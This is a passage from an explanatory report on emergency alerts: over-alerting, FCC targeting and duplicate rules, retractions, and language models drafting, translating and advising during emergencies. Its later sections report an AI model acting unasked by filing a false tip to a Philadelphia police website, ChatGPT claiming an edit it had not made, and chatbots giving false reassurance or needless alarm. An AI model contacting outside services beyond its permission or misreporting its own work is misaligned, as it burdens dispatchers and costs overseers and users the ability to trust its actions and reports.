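| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms per ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

At the power industry's peak alarm rate, an alarm arrives every 1.7 seconds, too fast for operators even to read. The targets are achievable, however. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports that about a third of the 37 operator consoles studied at refineries and petrochemical plants averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation.

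These numbers are targets, so a plant that exceeds them still issues the next alarm. Engineers then look for the cause, as Chemical Engineering recommends, which may be a handful of badly set alarms. Emerson's table includes a measure of this, under which the ten most frequent alarms should make up no more than about 5 per cent of the total and a share above 20 per cent calls for action.

One alert every ten minutes is a target for trained operators on shift and would be far too frequent for the public, but the method still transfers well. An alerting authority could count how many alerts each neighbourhood received in a year and how many were relevant to the people who got them, then investigate the neighbourhoods with the worst figures.

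### People who switch alerts off

Irrelevant alerts may also lead people to opt out. During the repeated alerts in Los Angeles, Kevin McGowan, the county's emergency management director, publicly urged residents not to disable alerts on their phones. People who switch alerts off also miss the relevant ones until they remember to switch them back on.

Irrelevant alerts could lead many people to opt out even if each alert affects only a small share of recipients. If each one led one recipient in 1,000 to switch alerts off, 11 alerts to 10 million people would remove about 109,000 phones from the system. That rate is hypothetical, and the true one could be much lower. The FCC believes that fewer duplicate alerts would help keep people from opting out, but in 2026 it was still asking the public whether badly targeted alerts cause people to opt out.

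Over-alerting can also discourage authorities from using an alerting system when people need it. APCO, an association of public safety communications officials, told the FCC that authorities are less likely to use alerting systems because of the consequences of poor targeting. During the January fires, authorities in Los Angeles County did not send evacuation orders by radio and television because the orders would have reached people they did not concern and might have sent some of them towards the fires.

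Silent alerts are a partial remedy because they reduce the disturbance without reducing the number of messages. In February 2025 the FCC changed its rules to let authorities send silent phone alerts, according to TV Technology's *FCC Updates Wireless Emergency Alerts to Enable Silent Alerts*. Silent alerts suit an overnight update about a road closure, but not an evacuation order.

### When a true alert reaches too many people at once

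An instruction can be right for every recipient and still do harm if they all obey it at the same time. Suppose a valley has 3,000 households, each with one car, and a single road out that carries 1,000 cars an hour. A fire will reach 600 of the households in one hour and the other 2,400 in four hours.

If the sheriff tells everyone to leave now, the cars join the queue in no particular order. In the first hour 1,000 people get out, including on average 200 of the 600 in immediate danger. If the sheriff alerts the 600 first, they are all out in 36 minutes, and the rest follow within three hours of the first alert. Both plans use the same road and the same true information. The Washington siren alarm caused this kind of queue even though no wave was coming.

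Emergency phone lines fill up in the same way. If an alert reaches 10 million people and one in 1,000 calls for advice, the line receives 10,000 calls. A centre with 50 call-takers who spend two minutes on each call would need almost seven hours to answer them all, and someone reporting a heart attack would have to wait in the same queue. Los Angeles County directed people with questions to 211, a separate information line, and added capacity there. An alert that includes such a number, or a link to a map, reduces the load on the emergency line.

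### Which controls exist and which are proposals

In its 2026 document, the FCC made proposals on targeting and duplicate alerts, and asked how long carriers should repeat an alert. None of the proposals had taken effect when the agency published the document.

| Control | Current US position | Proposal or question in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic targeting | Carriers may overshoot by a tenth of a mile, with exceptions | End most exceptions |
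| Suppressing duplicates | Phones must do it, using each carrier's own identifiers | One identifier for all carriers |
| Expiry | Alerts have an active period, but carriers repeat them on different schedules | Repeat at least once a minute, and stop 24-hour alerts five minutes early |
| Audience ceiling | Genasys software warns senders about county-wide alerts | Not among the FCC's proposals |
| Automatic shut-off | Los Angeles County changed systems by decision of its staff | Not among the FCC's proposals |
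| Prepared retraction | Depends on the authority | Not among the FCC's proposals |

### Geographic targeting

Accurate targeting depends on the phone as well as the tower. The network broadcasts the alert along with the coordinates of the target area. Each phone compares those coordinates with its own position and shows the alert only if it is inside the area. A phone with location services off cannot make the comparison, so it shows every alert it receives.

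In 2022 the FCC and 37 emergency agencies tested the geographic targeting of alerts with volunteers, who chose their own location settings. More than two-thirds of the phones that could compare their location with the target area failed to suppress the test alert when they should have. Carriers told the FCC that disabled location services were the main reason these phones showed alerts outside the target area.

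The FCC proposes that an incoming alert briefly turn on a phone's location services. The phone would use its position only for the alert, delete it at once and never transmit it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had objected to an earlier version of the idea, arguing that people must be able to opt out of location services for their own safety. Apple noted that finding a position uses battery power, which matters in a power cut. The privacy objection is weaker if the position never leaves the phone, although owners who turn location off would have to trust that it stays off for every other use.

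Another exception covers alerts that name a county by its code. These carry no coordinates, so phones far outside the county may show them. The FCC wants such alerts to meet the same standard, perhaps by using Census Bureau boundaries to turn each code into a shape. In Los Angeles, that might have kept the alert off phones in neighbouring counties, but the 10 million people inside the county would still have received it because it was addressed to the whole county.

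Alerts that reach people outside the intended area can also lead to further alerts. In June 2024, a Massachusetts message about a failure of the state's 911 service reached people in nearby states. It did not name its sender, and authorities in neighbouring states had to send their own alerts to say that their 911 lines were working.

The FCC proposes to let radio and television stations use the precise shapes, but not require them to. The shapes would help a station decide whether to broadcast an alert, but a conventional broadcast would still reach the station's whole audience. King County, which includes Seattle, told the FCC that a broadcast alert there covers six counties and could reach 4.5 million people. Alerting people slightly outside the danger area is useful, however. Sonoma County asked for enough overshoot to reach travellers about to enter it.

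### Suppressing duplicates

Phones already have to hide repeats of an alert they have shown. They identify repeats by the alert's identification number, but each carrier assigns its own number, so a phone that roams onto another network can display the same alert again. On one carrier, this can also happen when a phone moves between older and newer parts of the network.

The FCC proposes a universal identifier that stays with the alert on every network. The federal gateway already gives each alert a unique number, but that number is too long to broadcast easily, so the FCC suggests shortening it with a hash, a type of calculation also used in digital signatures.

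A short identifier could again cause a phone to block a true alert, because if two different alerts happen to get the same number, the phone hides the second as a duplicate. If a phone remembers alerts for 24 hours and receives 20 in that time, there are 190 possible pairs. With a 16-bit identifier, which has 65,536 values, the chance that at least one pair matches is about 0.3 per cent. A 32-bit identifier reduces the chance to about one in 23 million, which justifies the two extra bytes per message.

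People can also mistake an update for a duplicate, even when the phone distinguishes the two. ATIS, a telecommunications standards group, warned the FCC that several similar messages in a short time may look like repeats. Los Angeles County now includes the date and time in its message templates, which lets readers see which warning is newer.

### Expiry times

Carriers differ in how often they repeat an alert while it is active. In a 2021 test, AT&T repeated it every minute, T-Mobile repeated it several times a few minutes apart, and Verizon repeated it once. Repeating an alert reaches people who enter the area later or who had no signal at first. The FCC asks whether every carrier should repeat alerts at least once a minute until they expire.

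That would make a sensible expiry time more important. A 24-hour alert broadcast once a minute goes out 1,440 times, and the phone has to recognise all but the first as repeats. In January 2025 some phones in Kansas showed a 24-hour alert again just after it expired. The FCC has found that a phone can erase its record of an alert slightly before the network stops sending it, and then treat the next broadcast as new. Stopping broadcasts five minutes early would prevent this.

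Shorter active periods would reduce the problem further. Verizon proposed repeating alerts frequently only for the first 15 minutes. That may be too short for a fast fire, because people keep driving into the area. The sender should therefore choose a period that suits the hazard and renew it if the danger lasts.

### Audience ceilings and automatic shut-off

An audience ceiling would let one person alert a neighbourhood but require a second approval for a message to, say, half a million people. Genasys has added a milder version to its software, which now flags an alert with no specific target area and notifies the sender that it will go to the whole county, according to CBS News' *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles*.

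Hawaii's confirmation prompt failed because the officer meant to send a missile alert. A Los Angeles operator who meant to warn three communities would have had good reason to stop if a prompt had included the words "10 million people". But the prompt would have to describe the alert as the gateway received it, not as the operator drew it. The county knew of nothing unusual on the operators' screens while they prepared the message. Ideally, the gateway would calculate the size of the audience and hold any alert that would reach far more people than the sender's stated estimate. Instructions that lose their value in seconds, such as earthquake alerts, would need an exemption.

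An automatic shut-off goes further by suspending a sender after an anomaly, such as a cancelled message reappearing or an alert covering 100 times the usual area. In Los Angeles, people made the decision to suspend the sender more than a day after the first error, when the county announced that it would switch from Genasys to the state's system for phone alerts. County staff chose the wording and area of each alert, and the state's warning centre sent it, until the county returned to Genasys on 30 January.

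A shut-off without a backup could leave a county unable to send warnings during a fire. Even with a backup, it may slow warnings down. Genasys says its platform cut the average time between an evacuation request and an alert from 40–60 minutes to six. An attacker could also trigger the shut-off to stop an authority from sending alerts. The shut-off should therefore suspend only the faulty route, notify staff at once and pass new alerts to a second system, and the authority should test that handover before fire season.

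### Prepared retractions

Los Angeles cancelled its alert in under three minutes, but people who had already read it waited about 20 more minutes for an explanation. Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct its alert. Ontario took 108 minutes, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro, after a duty officer mistakenly sent an alert about the Pickering nuclear station in January 2020.

A template written in advance can remove most of this delay, but "disregard the last message" is not always safe. In Los Angeles the warning was still valid around the Kenneth Fire, and a West Hills resident who obeyed such a message might have stayed in danger. A better template would read: "The 3:56 PM evacuation warning applies only to West Hills, Calabasas and Agoura Hills. If you are elsewhere, this warning does not apply to you." This wording identifies the alert being corrected and who should still act, without implying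 that people near the other fires are safe.

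## Language models that write or issue urgent instructions

A county with no retraction template could have a language model write one in seconds, and some emergency managers already use these models to warn the public. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast, an emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that the manager had made the graphic with a chatbot and that it was inaccurate. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, said the manager had wanted people to focus on the risk in his county and the chatbot had produced what he wanted.

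A language model can draft a message for an official to send, advise someone who asks for help, or contact people and services without being asked. An official can catch mistakes in a draft and a user can question bad advice, but when a model acts unasked, the first person to see a mistake may be the recipient.

### Drafting alerts for officials

Most emergency management agencies don't let staff use generative AI, according to Bittle, but Myers and most other experts think its use is already widespread. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 case study from Virginia Tech, found in workshops that most American emergency managers were cautious about AI, citing bias and the difficulty of seeing how it reaches its results.

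Language models are appealing for this task because people often write poor alerts. Sutton (2025) testified in December that US authorities use jargon where they should name the hazard and the action. One county uses "Level 3" where its neighbour uses "Go Status" or "mandatory evacuation", so a driver who crosses the county line has to learn a new term. A model could rewrite all three as "leave now". *CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of more than 400,000 warning messages for training models to do this work.

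In tests of readers' perceptions, AI-written safety messages have compared well with human-written ones. In February 2025, a University of Texas team ran Facebook advertisements about preparing for emergencies, some written by people and some by AI. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025) reports that the AI versions caused more concern and that readers often found them more credible, while the human versions made people feel safer. Concern may be more useful than comfort if it leads people to prepare, but the team measured clicks, comments and likes, which don't show whether anyone prepared.

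*Working With AI to Persuade* (Karinshak and colleagues, 2023) compared vaccination messages from GPT-3, an early language model, with messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Readers rated GPT-3's messages as more effective and better argued, but they liked messages less when they were labelled as AI-written, so labelling can cancel some of this advantage. The researchers had selected good examples of GPT-3's messages, as a careful official would.

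The sender's identity also matters. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China, who trusted government warnings more than warnings from an AI. Trust was higher still when both gave the same message. This is compatible with the Texas result, because a warning drafted by a model and issued in a sheriff's name could have both good wording and a trusted sender. When the two sources disagreed, people tended to follow whichever gave the higher level of warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. An AI that raises needless alarm could therefore lead people to act even when the government gives a lower level of warning.

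None of these experiments asked people to leave home. A small error in an evacuation notice is more likely to hurt someone than one in a preparedness advertisement. If an official types "flooding near Mill Street, tell people to go", a model might produce a polished message with a shelter and a route that nobody has checked. The polish makes errors harder for the official to notice, because clumsy wording is no longer there as a sign that the facts may be careless too.

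### Translating US weather warnings

About 26 million people in the United States have limited ability to understand English, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's watchdog. The National Weather Service sends its phone alerts in English and Spanish. Between December 2019 and December 2024, state and local authorities, which issue evacuation orders, sent most of their phone alerts in English only.

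The Weather Service has worked with the company LILT to train a translation system on the Service's forecasts. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where bilingual forecasters corrected the system's Spanish and the system learned from each correction.

| Product | Time to translate before | Time in 2023 | Word accuracy before training | 2022 | 2023 |
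|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical weather outlook | 10–30 minutes | 2–3 minutes | about 65% | 95% | 99% |
| Public hurricane advisory | 45–60 minutes | 5–7 minutes | about 65% | 95% | 99% |

"Word accuracy" here means how closely the system's predicted words matched the forecaster's final version. It isn't an error rate, because a mismatch may be a harmless synonym, and one wrong word can reverse an instruction. If one word in 100 were wrong at random, about 55 per cent of 60-word warnings would have no errors.

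The score also leaves out the translations most relevant here. LILT doesn't calculate word accuracy for Instant Translate, a mode in which the system can translate urgent warnings on its own, and Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues give no error rate for it. The Weather Service has a second, untrained model turn the translation back into English and compares the result with the original. This check can make a translation look better or worse than it is. The system's Spanish for "Tropical Weather Outlook" was identical to the preferred human version, yet it scored 6.6 out of 100 on a common measure on which anything under 15 counts as bad. Urgent directives are mostly short phrases, which score poorly on that measure.

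Specialised training still seems worthwhile. Grist gives the example of a general-purpose tool translating "tornado watch" as "tornado clock". During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated a correct Spanish post back into English and rendered the term for "storm surge" as "cyclonic dizziness". That error was obvious, but Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues point out that an omission is more dangerous because the remaining text can read perfectly well.

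The Weather Service's website warns readers of possible translation errors and adds that "the English text is always the authorized version". That disclaimer protects the agency more than it helps readers who can't read English.

Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, tested what readers would do. In October 2024 they had ChatGPT translate an Australian government page on surviving earthquakes into Chinese and Spanish, then showed native speakers a shortened version. The English advice was not to use a doorway unless you knew it was strong. Only 44 per cent of Spanish readers and 66 per cent of Chinese readers understood this as advice about sheltering under a door frame. Some Spanish readers thought it meant not to open a door or not to go through one.

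These figures make the translation look worse than it was, because the researchers had kept the passages they thought were faulty. But the readers were language students, who probably cope with odd phrasing better than most people. When asked to list the features of good warnings and then revise its work, ChatGPT fixed the Spanish "doorway" but left the Chinese unclear. It also stated that it had changed another phrase when it had not.

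Human revision gave limited protection against translation errors. When the Spanish students received the English text and corrected the translation themselves, only 13 per cent changed the word for "doorway", perhaps because the rest had not seen a problem. Fluent text gives reviewers little help in noticing errors.

Ayvazyan and colleagues favour templates that people translate and check before an emergency, with the details filled in later. The FCC has taken a similar approach and will require wireless carriers to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages from 2028. A template for "evacuate now" needs checking only once, but a fixed template has no wording for a particular event, such as a bridge collapse on Oak Road.

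The translations also stopped briefly after the LILT contract expired in March 2025, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). By December 2025, about a quarter of forecast offices were taking part, in five languages. GAO found that the project had no measurable performance goals, which makes it hard to say how many errors would be too many.

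### Advice to one person

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to assess written medical cases using either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use. Participants named the likely condition and chose how urgently to seek help, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

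| | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than people without one. Much of the information the models could provide did not reach users. Users left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of the chats, and users then failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

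The models in that trial, including GPT-4o, are now well out of date. Better models should close part of the gap by asking for missing symptoms, but a higher exam score alone wouldn't show that they do.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and varied each one in 16 ways. The product recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. When a friend or relative in the case played down the symptoms, borderline recommendations shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. No patients took part, so the study did not measure how people respond to the advice. The cases were also designed to be hard, so the 52 per cent figure does not estimate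 how often ordinary users with emergencies would get bad advice.

Weather advice has a simpler weakness, which is that the model may not know a warning exists. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, replayed real Weather Service alerts through an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude, changing what it could see and how the developer had instructed it. A response counted as false reassurance if it implied that conditions were calm while a warning was active. Four of the five set-ups gave these results:

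| What the assistant had | False reassurance during a real alert |
|---|---|
| Alert data and the developer's full instructions | 0 of 66 |
| Alert data and neutral instructions | 0 of 69 |
| No alert data, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 (38%) |
| No alert data, with an instruction to admit that it could not see alerts | 31 of 69 (45%) |

Giving the model access to alerts solved the problem, whereas instructing it to say that it could not see them did not. The model wrote as if there were no alert, without ever denying that one existed. This is harder for a user to notice than a denial, and an automated check missed 53 of the 57 cases. One person labelled all the responses, and a second might have labelled some differently, but the difference between 0 and 38 per cent would probably remain.

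The same assistant could also alarm people needlessly. When given alert data but neutral instructions, it raised some alarm in 87.5 per cent of cases where there was no alert. If one question in 100 came during a real alert, and the assistant always raised the alarm then, about 1 per cent of its alarms would be right, as with the factory gas sensor. The developer's full instructions eliminated the needless alarms, so a few lines of text that users never see can determine how alarming an assistant is. The developer also has to filter out the Weather Service's test messages, which this system at first treated as real alerts.

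### When a model acts unasked

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Detecting and reporting the incident took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable". In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including this one, during tests and internal work.

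The tip did no known harm, but Anthropic can take little credit because the tip was stopped at the receiving end. A murder investigator can also let a tip wait. An emergency dispatcher who receives a report of a gunman has to send officers before anyone can establish who or what wrote it, and the cancelled alert at Kenwood High School showed the danger of doing so. Hawaii's officials knew within two minutes that their missile alert was false, but nobody at Anthropic could have corrected the tip in July because nobody had noticed it.

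New car models in the European Union must automatically call the emergency number when their sensors detect a serious crash. The system reports a few fixed facts, including the car's position, and opens a voice line so that a dispatcher can ask whether anyone is hurt. A language model that calls for help based on its own assessment of a situation has no such fixed trigger, and it writes the evidence as well as the request.

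After the disclosure, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the route without relying on the model's judgement, but it doesn't affect the many assistants that customers deliberately connect to email, telephones and the web.

### How a model differs from a siren

Engineers can't test every message a language model might give, as they can with the orders of a collision avoidance unit, because the model writes each message on request and a small change in the request can change the message. Test results also go out of date. Some of the translation errors that Ayvazyan and colleagues found in October 2024 had disappeared by April 2025, though the researchers had changed nothing on their side. An update could also introduce new errors without notice.

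Unlike a siren, a language model's wording always suggests some degree of certainty. In the income-prediction experiment by Behzad and colleagues, some participants were more likely to follow the model's wrong advice when the model displayed too much confidence. A chatbot can have a similar effect without displaying a number, because "go to the emergency department now" sounds equally sure whether the model has good evidence or hardly any. Developers can also make a chatbot seem more credible by changing its style, without making its information more accurate. The University of Florida's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Can Help Diverse Communities Prepare for Florida Hurricanes* reports that people found GPT-4 chatbots more credible when they were formal or fitted the user's cultural background, and that credible chatbots encouraged people to act.

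Personal advice is valuable because general alerts don't suit everyone. Ruth could tell an assistant that her son is across the creek and ask which road to take. But her neighbour's assistant may give him different advice. When they talk, they will be comparing two private conversations that no official has seen, rather than checking one message against another source.

An assistant can also answer doubts immediately, which might shorten the milling that delays most evacuations. Whether that helps depends on the quality of the answer, because a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong instruction as easily as for a right one. The ChatGPT Health test suggests that a model can also abandon a right instruction when someone doubts it, unlike a smoke alarm, which keeps sounding.

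Everyone who asks the same model may get the same mistake, whereas neighbours make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Beaty (2025) reports in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* that the chatbot Grok wrongly told users that the tsunami alerts issued around the Pacific on 29 July 2025 had been cancelled. Correct advice can also cause trouble if it sends everybody to one place. This problem motivated MIT Lincoln Laboratory's prototype chatbot, *CrisisChat*, because people who choose a shelter independently affect how much room is left for everyone else. A model with access to all the requests might spread people between shelters better than any broadcast alert.

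Rare errors also add up. If, hypothetically, an assistant made one false emergency report per million conversations and held 50 million conversations a day, dispatchers would receive 50 false reports daily. A test of a few thousand conversations would almost certainly miss an error that rare.

### What developers' rules and the law require

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise. A shop's customer-service bot should therefore respond to a customer who describes a heart attack. The same document tells Claude to more or less rule out, for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because Anthropic doesn't think the model's judgement is good enough. The Philadelphia tip came months later,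 which suggests that a written rule may not control what a model does.

OpenAI's usage policies from October 2025 forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as medicine and essential government services. This suggests that a county could use OpenAI's models to draft evacuation orders, but not to issue them without human review. OpenAI's Model Spec, its guide to model behaviour, now puts faithfulness to human intent first and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of that intent. This weighs against a model acting unasked, though the word "ordinarily" leaves room for argument about what it should do when a user has stopped replying.

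Laws mostly address related questions, such as whether AI-generated text must be labelled. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is artificial, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. An alert that meets both conditions therefore needs no label. That seems sensible, because a label may reduce trust in a message that an official has already vouched for.

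In the United States, FCC rules forbid anyone to broadcast the Emergency Alert System's tones except in a real emergency or an authorised test. These rules do not cover a chatbot that types "evacuate now", because it does not use the tones. California and New York require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Pennsylvania's offence of making a false report applies to a person who knowingly gives the police false information, and it is unclear who that would be when a model sends a tip that nobody at the company knows about. None of these laws sets an accuracy standard for a model that tells its user to flee, stay or go to hospital.

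### Speed, languages and places without warnings

Supporters of wider use can point out that the alternative to a flawed translation is often an English message that some readers can't use. A forecaster who needs an hour to translate a hurricane advisory will not translate a tornado warning in time, and a county with no Vietnamese speakers on staff will not translate a warning into Vietnamese at all.

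Suppose that 95 per cent of readers understand a machine translation correctly, 5 per cent are misled, and all of them would otherwise learn nothing. The translation then does more good than harm unless the harm to each misled reader is more than 19 times the benefit to each informed one. For the Spanish doorway instruction, which 44 per cent understood correctly and 46 per cent did not, the harm per reader would have to be slightly smaller than the benefit. The argument for speed is therefore strong when a system's error rate is known to be low, but the Weather Service has not published an error rate for its automatic mode.

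The case for restriction is weakest for translation, because an official has already decided that the threat is real and what people should do. It is stronger for medical advice, where the model itself makes the judgement. But under a ban, some users would search the web instead of seeing a doctor. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using older chatbots chose care about as well as people using their own methods.

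Places with no alerting service seem to have the most to gain from language models, but they lack the data the models need. Fadurudeen's assistant reliably avoided false reassurance only when it had access to official alerts, and a country without a warning system has no alerts to give it. A model there can still explain, in almost any language, that people on a beach should move uphill when the ground shakes for a long time or the sea draws back, but it can't warn them that a tsunami is coming.
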